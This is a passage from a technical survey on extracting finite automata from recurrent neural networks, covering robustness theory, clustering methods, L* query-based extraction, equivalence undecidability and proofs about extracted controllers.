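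Much depends on the word "robustly". *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) explains that Casey's noise can move the hidden state by up to some fixed distance $\varepsilon$ at every step, and that the network must still never give a wrong answer.

A network that stays correct when noise moves its hidden state by up to $\varepsilon$ must keep different DFA states in separate regions. Suppose two strings lead to different states of the smallest DFA. Then some continuation is acceptable after one string but not the other. If the two hidden states were within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, noise could move both to the midpoint, where the network would give the same answer to the continuation in both cases, and one answer would be wrong. So the hidden states must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them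 do not overlap. Only finitely many such balls fit in a bounded space, so a robust network with bounded hidden states can recognise only regular languages.

Casey drew this last conclusion too, but his first proof wrongly assumed that a bounded closed set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors. Maass and Orponen gave a counterexample, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, which all fit between 0 and 1. They proved the conclusion in a different way, even for networks that need only be right with a fixed probability above one half. Casey later repaired his proof in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

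The type of noise also matters. Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, some network recognises it perfectly despite sufficiently small bounded noise. But Gaussian noise occasionally moves a hidden state a long way, and Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with such noise cannot recognise many regular languages at all.

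Kolen and Casey describe different networks, so their claims are compatible. Kolen's network is not robust, because a displacement of less than 0.02 changes its output within seven steps. In a robust network, nearby hidden states may still move apart, but they stay in the same region and so produce the same outputs.

It can be hard to tell whether Casey's theorem applies to a given network. It does not apply to the network that Wang and colleagues trained on grammar 4, which was perfect on short strings but almost always wrong at length 200. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports more promising networks, trained only on short strings, that often classified every test string correctly at lengths up to 1,000. Even these results do not prove robustness, because a finite test cannot cover every string and every disturbance.

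The theorem doesn't guarantee that k-means will find the regions either. A region can have any shape and may be in several separate pieces, while k-means draws straight borders around a fixed number of centres. Blair and Pollack draw a more limited guarantee from Casey's work, that grid extraction will recover the DFA from a robust network if the grid is fine enough.

### Clusters before training

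Training may contribute little to forming clusters, even ones that match a grammar. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004) showed in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* that when a network starts with small random weights, its hidden states group by the most recent characters before any training.

The equation of the Elman network explains why. Suppose the network is in one of two hidden states, $h$ or $h'$, and then reads the same character. The character adds the same vector in both cases, and tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, so

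$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \|W\| \, \|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. If $\|W\|$ is 0.3, each shared character reduces the distance to at most 30% of what it was, and three shared characters reduce it to less than 3%. Strings with the same ending therefore lead to nearly the same hidden state, whatever came earlier.

As an example, take a network with a single hidden unit and the arbitrary rule $h_t = \tanh(0.3\,h_{t-1} + u)$, where $u$ is 0.5 for the character 1 and −0.5 for the character 0. Starting from 0, it reaches these values after three characters:

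| Last two characters | Hidden values |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.58 (after 111), 0.54 (after 011) |
| 01 | 0.38 (after 101), 0.32 (after 001) |
| 10 | −0.32 (after 110), −0.38 (after 010) |
| 00 | −0.54 (after 100), −0.58 (after 000) |

K-means with four clusters would find exactly these four groups. In the no-three-zeros language, states A, B and C represent strings that end in no zeros, one zero and two zeros, respectively. The last two characters are enough to tell these states apart, so the untrained network already has clusters for all three. It lacks a cluster only for state D, which requires remembering a 000 that may have occurred long ago.

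The control is to cluster the same network before training, with the same method and number of clusters, and to credit training only with the improvement. Tiňo and colleagues also recommend comparing a trained network with a variable-length Markov model, which predicts the next character from a limited number of recent ones. Clusters that match the grammar are much better evidence of learning in grammar 5, which requires even numbers of 0s and of 1s, because the last few characters of a long random string give no information about the state.

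The Reber grammar experiments by Cleeremans and colleagues partly pass this test. The last two letters always determine the node in that grammar, so an untrained network could separate the nodes to some extent. But we would expect an untrained network to group hidden states mainly by the latest letter, and the trained network did not group them that way.

### Measuring ambiguity in 1,950 networks

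The broadest test of state clustering is *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,950 trained networks, 1,350 for regular languages and 600 for context-free ones.

The 59 regular languages included Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 7, a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT, and 54 randomly generated machines with up to 12 states. Muškardin and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network, one with tanh and the other with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. They used three sizes of each network and trained each type and size twice on every language, which made 1,416 networks. They kept those with at least 80% accuracy. For each language, they trained on 50,000 strings of up to 15 characters, then collected about 10,000 hidden states from separate strings.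 For LSTMs, the hidden states included the memory vector.

While each network read a string, they tracked the state of the correct automaton, so every hidden state had a known label. They then measured how far each cluster mixed the labels. If cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ hidden states, of which $n_{qk}$ belong to automaton state $q$, its ambiguity is

$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k} \log_{|Q|} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k}$$

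where $Q$ is the set of automaton states and $|Q|$ is their number. The ambiguity is 0 if all the hidden states in a cluster have the same label, and 1 if the cluster mixes all the labels equally. Suppose the automaton has four states and a cluster of 100 hidden states contains 90 from state A and 10 from state B. Its ambiguity is $-(0.9 \log_4 0.9 + 0.1 \log_4 0.1)$, about 0.23. The weighted ambiguity of a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by size. If the other clusters contain 300 hidden states and are all pure, it is about 0.06.

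The table shows selected results, where $n$ is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. A perfect result has zero ambiguity. For the context-free languages, the table uses the simplest labels, which ignore the stack described below.

| Method | Average clusters, regular | Perfect, regular (of 1,350) | Mean weighted ambiguity, regular | Perfect, context-free (of 600) | Mean weighted ambiguity, context-free |
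|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 1,235 | 0.004 | 43 | 0.133 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 8 | 1,003 | 0.009 | 18 | 0.160 |
| K-means, $n$ clusters | 8.5 | 49 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.476 |
| K-means, $8n$ clusters | 67 | 783 | 0.018 | 10 | 0.245 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 639 | 0.050 | 12 | 0.376 |
| OPTICS | 156 | 16 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 1,331 | 0.005 | 260 | 0.079 |

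Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are classifiers trained on the correct labels, so they test whether flat borders can separate the classes. For regular languages, logistic regression found perfect borders in 91% of the networks. K-means, which clusters without labels, succeeded in less than 4% with one cluster per automaton state and in 58% with eight times as many clusters. The networks evidently split most automaton states into several groups, as in the smaller experiments of Wang and colleagues.

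DBSCAN, OPTICS and mean shift find regions where hidden states are dense. Mean shift at its narrowest setting appears to be the best method, but its success is partly trivial because very small clusters are easily pure, and a cluster of one always is. To save time, Muškardin and colleagues gave it only a quarter of the hidden states, about 2,500, and it made 391 clusters on average, or about six hidden states per cluster. They recognise this problem and say that the large number of clusters weakens the result.

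Of the four designs, GRUs had the least ambiguous clusters and Elman networks with ReLU had the most ambiguous. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues failed to extract grammar 5 from GRUs. The number of clusters may explain the difference, since they tried at most 15, while eight for each of the grammar's four states would be 32.

For regular languages, clusters were much less ambiguous in more accurate networks (correlation −0.80). Ambiguity also fell as accuracy rose during training, so the clusters were not simply left over from the initial weights. But the ambiguity score compares clusters with the correct grammar, not with the network's outputs. In a network with 85% accuracy, a mixed cluster may reflect the network's own errors, and an automaton that reproduced those errors could be more faithful than one with unambiguous states. Even zero ambiguity does not show that the network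 uses the distinctions between clusters, which can only be tested by an intervention.

### Languages that require counting

Results were far worse on the 15 context-free languages. To recognise these languages, an automaton needs a stack, a memory to which it can keep adding symbols. The simplest labels record only which of a small number of locations the finite part of the automaton is in. Logistic regression separated the locations perfectly in 7% of the networks, and k-means with $8n$ clusters did so in less than 2%. Muškardin and colleagues also tried adding the stack's height or top symbol to the labels, but this made little difference. Accuracy no longer predicted ambiguity, with a correlation of −0.01, though all 600 networks were above 80% accuracy, so there was less variation to correlate.

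No finite set of clusters is enough for the context-free language $a^n b^n$, which consists of strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. Suppose we group the hidden states of a perfect network into $K$ clusters and build a DFA from them. Among the $K+1$ strings $a, aa, \ldots, a^{K+1}$, at least two, $a^i$ and $a^j$, must lead to the same cluster. The DFA will then give the same answer to $a^i b^i$ and $a^j b^i$, but only $a^i b^i$ is in the language. More clusters let the DFA handle longer strings, but it always fails at some length.

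A network can avoid this limit by storing the count in a continuous value. For example, a hidden unit could start at 1, halve its value for each *a* and double it for each *b*. After equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, it would be back at 1. Clustering would easily separate 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but would probably merge 0.00098 and 0.00049, the values after ten and eleven *a*s. The extracted automaton would then have perfect fidelity on short strings but fail on long ones.

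Real networks can learn languages of this kind. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages and generalised in ways no DFA could. Such a network cannot be robust in Casey's sense if its hidden states are bounded, because noise of any fixed size eventually makes different counts indistinguishable. An LSTM's memory vector is not bounded in this way and can add 1 for each *a*, but a DFA with finitely many clusters still cannot track the count indefinitely.

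However, counting doesn't fully explain the results of Muškardin and colleagues. With the simplest labels, each cluster only had to correspond to a single location, and for $a^n b^n$ the location indicates little more than whether the *b*s have started. The networks may have stored the count and the location in the same hidden units, so that hidden states from different locations overlapped.

Muškardin and colleagues advise against analysing recurrent networks by clustering alone, and expect clustering to work even less well on natural language. They could not test this because natural language has no correct automaton to supply the labels. Researchers have found meaningful clusters in networks trained on running text, but they have to judge those clusters by other means.

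### How states merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the states of a network throughout training. Their main task was streaming parity, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A DFA with two states solves it. They trained a network with 100 ReLU units on every string of up to ten characters, and extracted an automaton after each epoch. In this automaton every string starts with a state of its own, and two strings share a state only if their hidden states almost coincide.

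At first the automaton had few states, which van Rossem and Saxe attribute to the small random weights. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, so the network had in effect memorised the training strings. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state and the automaton became finite. At that point the network's errors disappeared at all lengths at once, which they confirmed on strings of up to 10,000 characters.

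Nothing in training directly rewards merging. The explanation they propose relies on continuity. Suppose two strings require the same answers, now and after every continuation, and the network is already right about one of them. It can become right about the other by moving the second hidden state towards the first. From a simplified model of two nearby hidden states, they derive a rough condition for a complete merger. The two strings must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and

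$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. $G$ is the initial scale of the weights, assumed to be less than 1, so the right-hand side grows with $m$ and longer strings merge more easily. More data and smaller initial weights also make merging easier.

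The experiments agreed with the model in several respects. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. With too little data or too large initial weights, the network fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of length 100. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100%. States merged only above a certain string length, and many equivalent states never merged. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states, though minimisation reduced it to the correct two. Such extra states may be one reason k-means needed so many clusters in the experiments of Muškardin and colleagues.

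An automaton extracted during the tree stage could agree with the network on every training string and still contain no general rule. A correct automaton might appear a few epochs later, as it did between epochs 371 and 372 of Blair and Pollack's grammar 4 network. Researchers should therefore report when in training they extracted an automaton, and check that it stays the same if training continues.

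Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh units and on randomly generated regular tasks. Their model leaves out noise and any interaction beyond pairs of nearby states. They caution that an automaton may not fully describe networks that perform more complex tasks.

### Training networks to have discrete states

Researchers can also avoid clustering after training by building networks whose hidden states are discrete. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth noticed in 1993 that clusters became unstable when networks read longer strings. Their network used a step function instead of a continuous one, so each hidden unit could take only two values. A network with $d$ such units has at most $2^d$ hidden states, and a researcher can read its transitions directly.

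A step function makes the network harder to train because it is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope doesn't show how to change the weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained with the continuous function and ran the network with the step function, which meant the network they trained differed slightly from the one they used. Kolen also objected that efficient algorithms for learning finite automata already existed, and that the states clustered only because the step function forced them to, as in a digital circuit.

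Das and Mozer built the clustering into training instead. Their system, DOLCE, treats each hidden state as a noisy version of one of a finite set of true states, and learns to recover the true one. This assumes that the task needs only finitely many states, but a researcher might hope to use an extracted automaton to find out whether that is true.

State-regularised networks, which Wang and Niepert introduced in 2019 in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, soften the choice. The network learns $k$ vectors $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ that serve as its states. At each step it computes a provisional hidden state $u_t$ in the usual way, and then replaces it with a weighted average of the learned vectors:

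$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot s_i / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_t \cdot s_j / \tau}}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the network comes to choosing a single state. With two states whose products $u_t \cdot s_i$ are 2 and 1, the first receives 73% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. A low temperature makes the automaton easier to extract, but brings back some of the training difficulty of a step function. At a higher temperature, the hidden state is a mixture of states, and small differences between mixtures can carry information that the automaton leaves out.

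Discrete states also limit what a network can learn. If its memory consists only of $k$ states, it cannot recognise $a^n b^n$ at every length. A state-regularised LSTM avoids this limit by keeping its continuous memory vector, but its discrete states then describe only part of its memory. All these methods change the network, so an automaton extracted from a discrete network describes that network and not an ordinary one trained on the same strings.

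## Extracting automata by queries and counterexamples

With clustering, researchers group the hidden states first and check afterwards whether the automaton matches the network. They can instead run the network on chosen strings, build the smallest automaton consistent with its outputs, and then look for a string that the two classify differently. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav took this approach in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, using the L* algorithm, which was already three decades old.

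### The L* algorithm

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly if a teacher answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's hypothesized automaton is correct, and if not, the teacher must supply a counterexample. Neither kind of query alone is enough for learning in polynomial time. It also matters that the learner can choose strings to ask about, because finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Angluin's algorithm, L*, takes time polynomial in the number of states, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out.

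L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and the entry records whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix is acceptable after one but not the other, so no correct DFA can put them in the same state. L* therefore makes each distinct row a state. To find the transitions, it also fills in a row for every prefix extended by one character. It proposes a hypothesis once the table is closed (every extended prefix has the same row as some existing state) and consistent (prefixes with matching rows still have matching rows when extended by the same character).

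Suppose a network has learned the no-three-zeros language perfectly. The table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so their rows are all the same, and the first hypothesis is a single state that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000, and L* adds it to the table as a prefix, together with 0 and 00. The table is now inconsistent, because the empty string and 00 have the same row, but appending 0 to them gives 0, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. L* repairs this by adding the suffix 0. The empty string and 0 still have the same row, but appending 0 to them gives strings with different rows, so L* also adds the suffix 00.

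| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |

The four rows are the four states of the correct automaton. The extended prefixes 1, 01 and 001 have the same row as the empty string, so the character 1 leads back to A from A, B and C. Both 0000 and 0001 have the same row as 000, so D leads only to itself. The whole table requires the network's answers to just 19 different strings. (Weiss and colleagues describe a variant of L* that adds a suffix taken from the counterexample instead of its prefixes.)

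A hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct automaton, because some suffix must separate each pair of its states. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning a language whose smallest automaton has $n$ states takes at most $n-1$ counterexamples.

### A network as the teacher

Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query can't be answered this way because it concerns infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the hypothesis with a second automaton, which they call an abstraction of the network. To build it, they divide the space of hidden states into regions, as in grid extraction, and treat each region as a state. The first hidden state they find in a region determines that region's transitions.

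Weiss and colleagues then follow the same strings through the hypothesis and the abstraction, starting with the shortest. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. Two strings may also reach the same region but different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis has no redundant states, some suffix separates those two states. They add this suffix to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network's classification of either extended string differs from the hypothesis's, that string is a counterexample. If the classifications match for both, the region contains hidden states that the network treats differently, so they split the region.

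In the no-three-zeros example, the whole space is a single region at first. The hypothesis "accept everything" also has a single state, so the comparison would end immediately without finding a conflict. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string in advance and check every hypothesis against them. In this example, the rejected string could be 000. The four-state hypothesis passes this check, but the empty string and 0 reach the same region but different states, A and B. Adding the suffix 00 to each separates the states, because the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the hypothesis predicts. The region therefore has to be split. The search ends when no conflicts remain.

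The first, deliberately coarse split divides the space into up to 1,024 regions along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most. Each later split adds only one region, using a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw its curved border.

Every counterexample from this search is genuine, because the search checks it against the network. The result is less certain when the search finds none, because each region's transitions depend on one hidden state, and the search can miss a string whose hidden state behaves differently from the rest of its region. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the hypothesis and the abstraction does not guarantee agreement with the network.

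*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* describes the method's link between the automaton's states and regions of the hidden-state space as a strength. This link is limited evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because the search checks only the hidden states it visits and never intervenes on them.

### Extraction from networks trained on regular languages

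Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 hidden units on each of the seven Tomita grammars and extracted the correct automaton from every network in less than two seconds. K-means extraction had failed on GRUs trained on grammars 5 and 6, though those tests used different networks and few clusters.

For a harder test, Weiss and colleagues trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages that needed 5 or 10 states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, they recovered the training language exactly. When time ran out, they kept the last hypothesis, which usually agreed with the network on more than 99% of random strings, even at length 1,000. But it could be much too large. One had 155 states for a language that needs 10. The search stopped too early once, when it accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. The reported averages imply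 that this automaton agreed with its network on only about 80% of random strings.

Grid extraction did not finish on the networks trained on ten-state languages, even with only two intervals per hidden unit and 1,000 seconds to run. The incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they could process, but Weiss and colleagues note that with at least $2^{50}$ cells, almost every hidden state may have had its own cell.

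### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

The search also found errors in networks that had made none on their training sets of 20,000 to 40,000 strings or on test sets of 2,000. The table shows three of these networks. In every case, extraction was incomplete after 400 seconds.

| Language | Characters in alphabet | Network | A string it wrongly accepts | States in last hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
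| simple email addresses | 38 | LSTM | `25.net` | 134 |
| letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 31 | LSTM | `aca11` | 118 |
| lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | 8 | GRU | `[S,,` | 441 |

The email network accepts `25.net` although it contains no @. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample apart from the one supplied at the start. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced an automaton that rejected everything. L* did not produce a useful description of this network either, since its 134-state hypothesis was hardly better than chance on the training strings.

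For the digit language, a string must contain all the digits from 1 to 5 in order, possibly repeated and with letters anywhere. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton that matched this grammar and agreed with the network on every training and test string. An extraction method that stopped there would have produced a convincing result. After another 85 seconds, the search found `aca11`, which the network accepts although the digits 2 to 5 are missing.

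The final 118-state hypothesis agreed with this network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of random strings. This does not show that it is more faithful than the correct automaton, which also agreed with the network on all the training strings because the network had made no errors on them. Random strings are a weak test because they are almost never in this language. Only the counterexamples are evidence against the correct automaton as a description of the network.

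L* adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so its large hypotheses reflect complicated behaviour in the network, unlike the extra states that clustering creates. Because L* cannot treat a few of the network's errors as noise, it must reproduce them all, and the automaton grows until the time runs out.

Researchers who only want to find errors don't need to extract a complete automaton. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that checks whether every string a network accepts also satisfies a given rule, written as an automaton. The method combines L* with random testing. It found misclassified strings faster than random testing alone or extracting an automaton before checking it. If an error involves a loop in the hypothesis, repeating the loop gives a family of possible counterexamples.

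### Balanced parentheses

No finite automaton can recognize the language of balanced parentheses, just as none can recognize $a^n b^n$. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on this language, with letters scattered among parentheses nested up to 11 deep. They ran L* for 400 seconds, using either their own search or random sampling to find counterexamples.

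| Network | Search for counterexamples | Fidelity on training strings | Greatest depth handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

At first, each hypothesis described balanced parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. With a perfect network, this would have continued forever. Late in the GRU extraction, however, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, and the next hypothesis no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth. Random sampling did not find this error. It had trouble even with the behaviour the network had learned correctly, because random strings over 28 characters rarely contain deep, balanced parentheses. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced only automata that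 roughly approximated balanced parentheses up to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

### What random sampling can guarantee

Random sampling found fewer counterexamples, but it can provide a guarantee that the search through regions lacks. Angluin contrasts exact identification with a weaker criterion from Valiant, which assumes that test strings come from a probability distribution $D$. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its hypothesis has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

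To see where this guarantee comes from, suppose the hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the strings from $D$. The probability that $m$ independent strings reveal no disagreement is then less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

This is at most $\delta$ if $m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, 300 strings are enough. L* makes several equivalence queries, and a wrong hypothesis could pass any one of them by luck. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, we can allow a risk of $\delta/2^i$ at the $i$-th query, which requires $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2)$ strings. With the same values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, that is 369 strings for the first query and 993 for the tenth.

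The guarantee applies only to strings from $D$. Suppose $D$ is uniform over six-character strings made from the 38 characters of the email language. Only about one in 2 million of these ends in ".net", so an automaton that disagreed with the network on all of those and no others would satisfy the guarantee. It could still be wrong about many of the strings that people type into an email field. Similarly, a guarantee based on short strings doesn't cover long ones.

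### Why no algorithm can compare every network with an automaton

Weiss and colleagues called an exact equivalence test "likely to be intractable". In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that it is impossible for some networks that predict the next character. No algorithm can always decide whether such a network and an automaton that assigns probabilities to strings give every string the same probability. The networks in the proof have one layer of ReLU units, rational weights, and hidden states with unlimited precision.

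The proof uses a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The network stores the machine's memory in the digits of its hidden values. One hidden unit is 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 if the machine halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use an alphabet with the single character *a*. The halting unit supplies the logit of *a*, and a unit that is always 0 supplies the logit of the end of the string. As long as the machine runs, both logits are 0, so each option has probability 1/2, and a string of $n$ *a*s has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. A one-state automaton can assign the same probabilities. If the machine halts, the logit of *a* rises to 1 and the probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can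 decide that for every machine.

Therefore, no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata, since a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent. The construction also works for networks that accept or reject strings. If a network rejects whenever its halting unit is 1, it matches the rule "accept everything" only if the machine never halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the theorem holds for sigmoid and tanh units. The theorem also depends on unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible hidden states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But 100 hidden units with 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ hidden states, far too many to check one by one. The theorem also does not rule out a proof for a particular network.

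Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable, but it remains at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. For networks whose probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs by more than some value $c$ between the network and the automaton. It checks strings one by one until those it has checked account for at least $1-c$ of the probability in both models, since no remaining string can then differ by more than $c$. With a limit on length, this version is NP-hard, even for networks whose weights and hidden values need only two bits. However, the network in that proof does not use its hidden state, and the difficulty comes from a nondeterministic automaton, so the proof does not show that comparison with a deterministic automaton is hard.

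In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied whether given rules hold for a ReLU or Boolean network, whether they contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to verify, but no known efficient algorithm can always rule one out.

### A large comparison with clustering

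In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about L*. They trained 3,600 networks (3,200 according to their methods section) on the Tomita grammars and on balanced brackets with 2, 3, 6 or 8 types of bracket. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and multiplicative-integration networks, each trained from ten random starting points. They extracted automata with L*, k-means and self-organising maps, another clustering method. They called a method stable if the accuracy of its automata varied little between starting points.

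Dave and colleagues found that L* and clustering produced automata of similar accuracy from networks fully trained on the Tomita grammars, but those from L* were sometimes far larger. Grammar 5 needs four states, and the largest automata from L* had more than 200, while most of those from clustering had fewer than 10. They also stopped some training runs once validation accuracy passed 85%. From these partly trained networks, L* failed to produce valid automata for LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 3 and 7, while clustering gave fairly stable results. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method, especially for imperfect networks.

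But the comparison measured accuracy, not fidelity. A faithful automaton would have reproduced the errors of the partly trained networks, which got at least 10% of strings wrong. Dave and colleagues also extracted five automata from each network by clustering and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which favours automata that correct the network's errors. They state that L* requires a network with 100% accuracy. This is true if the aim is to recover the grammar, but L* can learn from any network whose own behaviour fits a finite automaton of manageable size.

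Their results on brackets are stronger evidence against L*. Some automata that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50%, although these networks could reach nearly 100%, which suggests low fidelity. Dave and colleagues observed that L* depended heavily on the initial counterexamples, especially for brackets. The search may therefore have accepted poor hypotheses too early, as it did with Weiss and colleagues' two-state automaton.

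### Lattice automata

L* needs a finite alphabet because it tries every character from every state. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) avoid this requirement by learning only from recordings of a network's inputs, hidden states and outputs, without making queries or searching for counterexamples. In a lattice automaton, each transition can carry a range of numbers instead of a single character. Their algorithm first arranges the recordings in a tree, with one branch for each distinct history. It then merges states that give the same output and have hidden states pointing in similar directions, an idea adapted from Merrill and Tsilivis.

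Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on versions that use real numbers instead of characters. The new grammar 4, for example, forbids three consecutive negative numbers. They report 100% fidelity for all 14 networks. These results replace an earlier version affected by programming errors. Five of the seven automata have one state fewer than the smallest DFA, presumably because a lattice automaton can reject a string by having no transition for it and so needs no separate rejecting state.

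The method guarantees that the automaton accepts every recorded string that the network accepted. The automaton may also accept strings that the network rejects, and with too few recordings it may reject strings that the network accepts. Slimi and colleagues found neither error in their tests, but the fidelity test does not seem to have been very demanding. The network for the original grammar 6 was only 99.89% accurate, yet a three-state automaton matched it perfectly. If this is the correct automaton, the fidelity test must have missed the network's errors. The new grammars are also easier than an infinite alphabet suggests, because only the sign of each number matters within the permitted range. The researcher must choose in advance how to divide the numbers into classes, and dividing them by sign turns these grammars back into the originals.

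### Proofs about an extracted controller

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover strings of every length. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) provide such proofs for automata extracted from networks that carry out algorithms. Each network controls a device that reads one symbol at a time from an unlimited grid, writes a symbol and moves. They trained the networks to add, multiply and simulate Turing machines by imitating a hand-written program. The training data included the program's reads, writes and moves, but not its internal states. One network learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of up to three digits, and made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 5,000 digits.

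Such tests cannot settle whether a network has learned the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues built a controller with only 14 states that imitates the addition program perfectly on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for two arbitrary controllers, a length up to which testing would be enough.

They extract a discrete controller in one of two ways. The first is a method similar to clustering. They link hidden states that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, treat each linked group as a state, and merge states until each symbol leads from any state to only one next state. If a contradiction arises, they halve $\varepsilon$ and start again. The second applies to networks whose hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each discrete state. They train these networks further until nearly all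 the probability is on one option, then keep only the most probable transition and action.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that extracted controllers behave exactly like the original programs on every valid input. Each proof matches the controller's states to stages of the program and shows that every step preserves the match. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, generated the proofs. Papazov and colleagues checked the arguments, and a program checks the finite lists of transitions.

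Papazov and colleagues prove that the extracted controllers are correct. To show that the controllers are also faithful to the networks, they need further assumptions, which they support with experiments but do not prove. For controllers extracted by linking hidden states, they assume that every future run of the network would fit the extracted graph. In one experiment, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, but a later run could still fail to fit it.

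For the networks with probabilities, they assume that the hidden state always stays within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the state in which all the probability is on the correct option. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most $\rho$, and the correct action leads every alternative by at least $\mu$ when the hidden state is exact. The network then always chooses the same action as the extracted controller if

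$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ must hold however long the network runs, and nearly certain transitions do not guarantee this. If a fraction $10^{-7}$ of the probability on the correct state leaks away at each step and never returns, more than 99% of it will be gone after 50 million steps, roughly the length of the longest runs that Papazov and colleagues tested. Further training made the leaks far smaller, but not zero.

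## Weights as strengths of character patterns in an input-switched network

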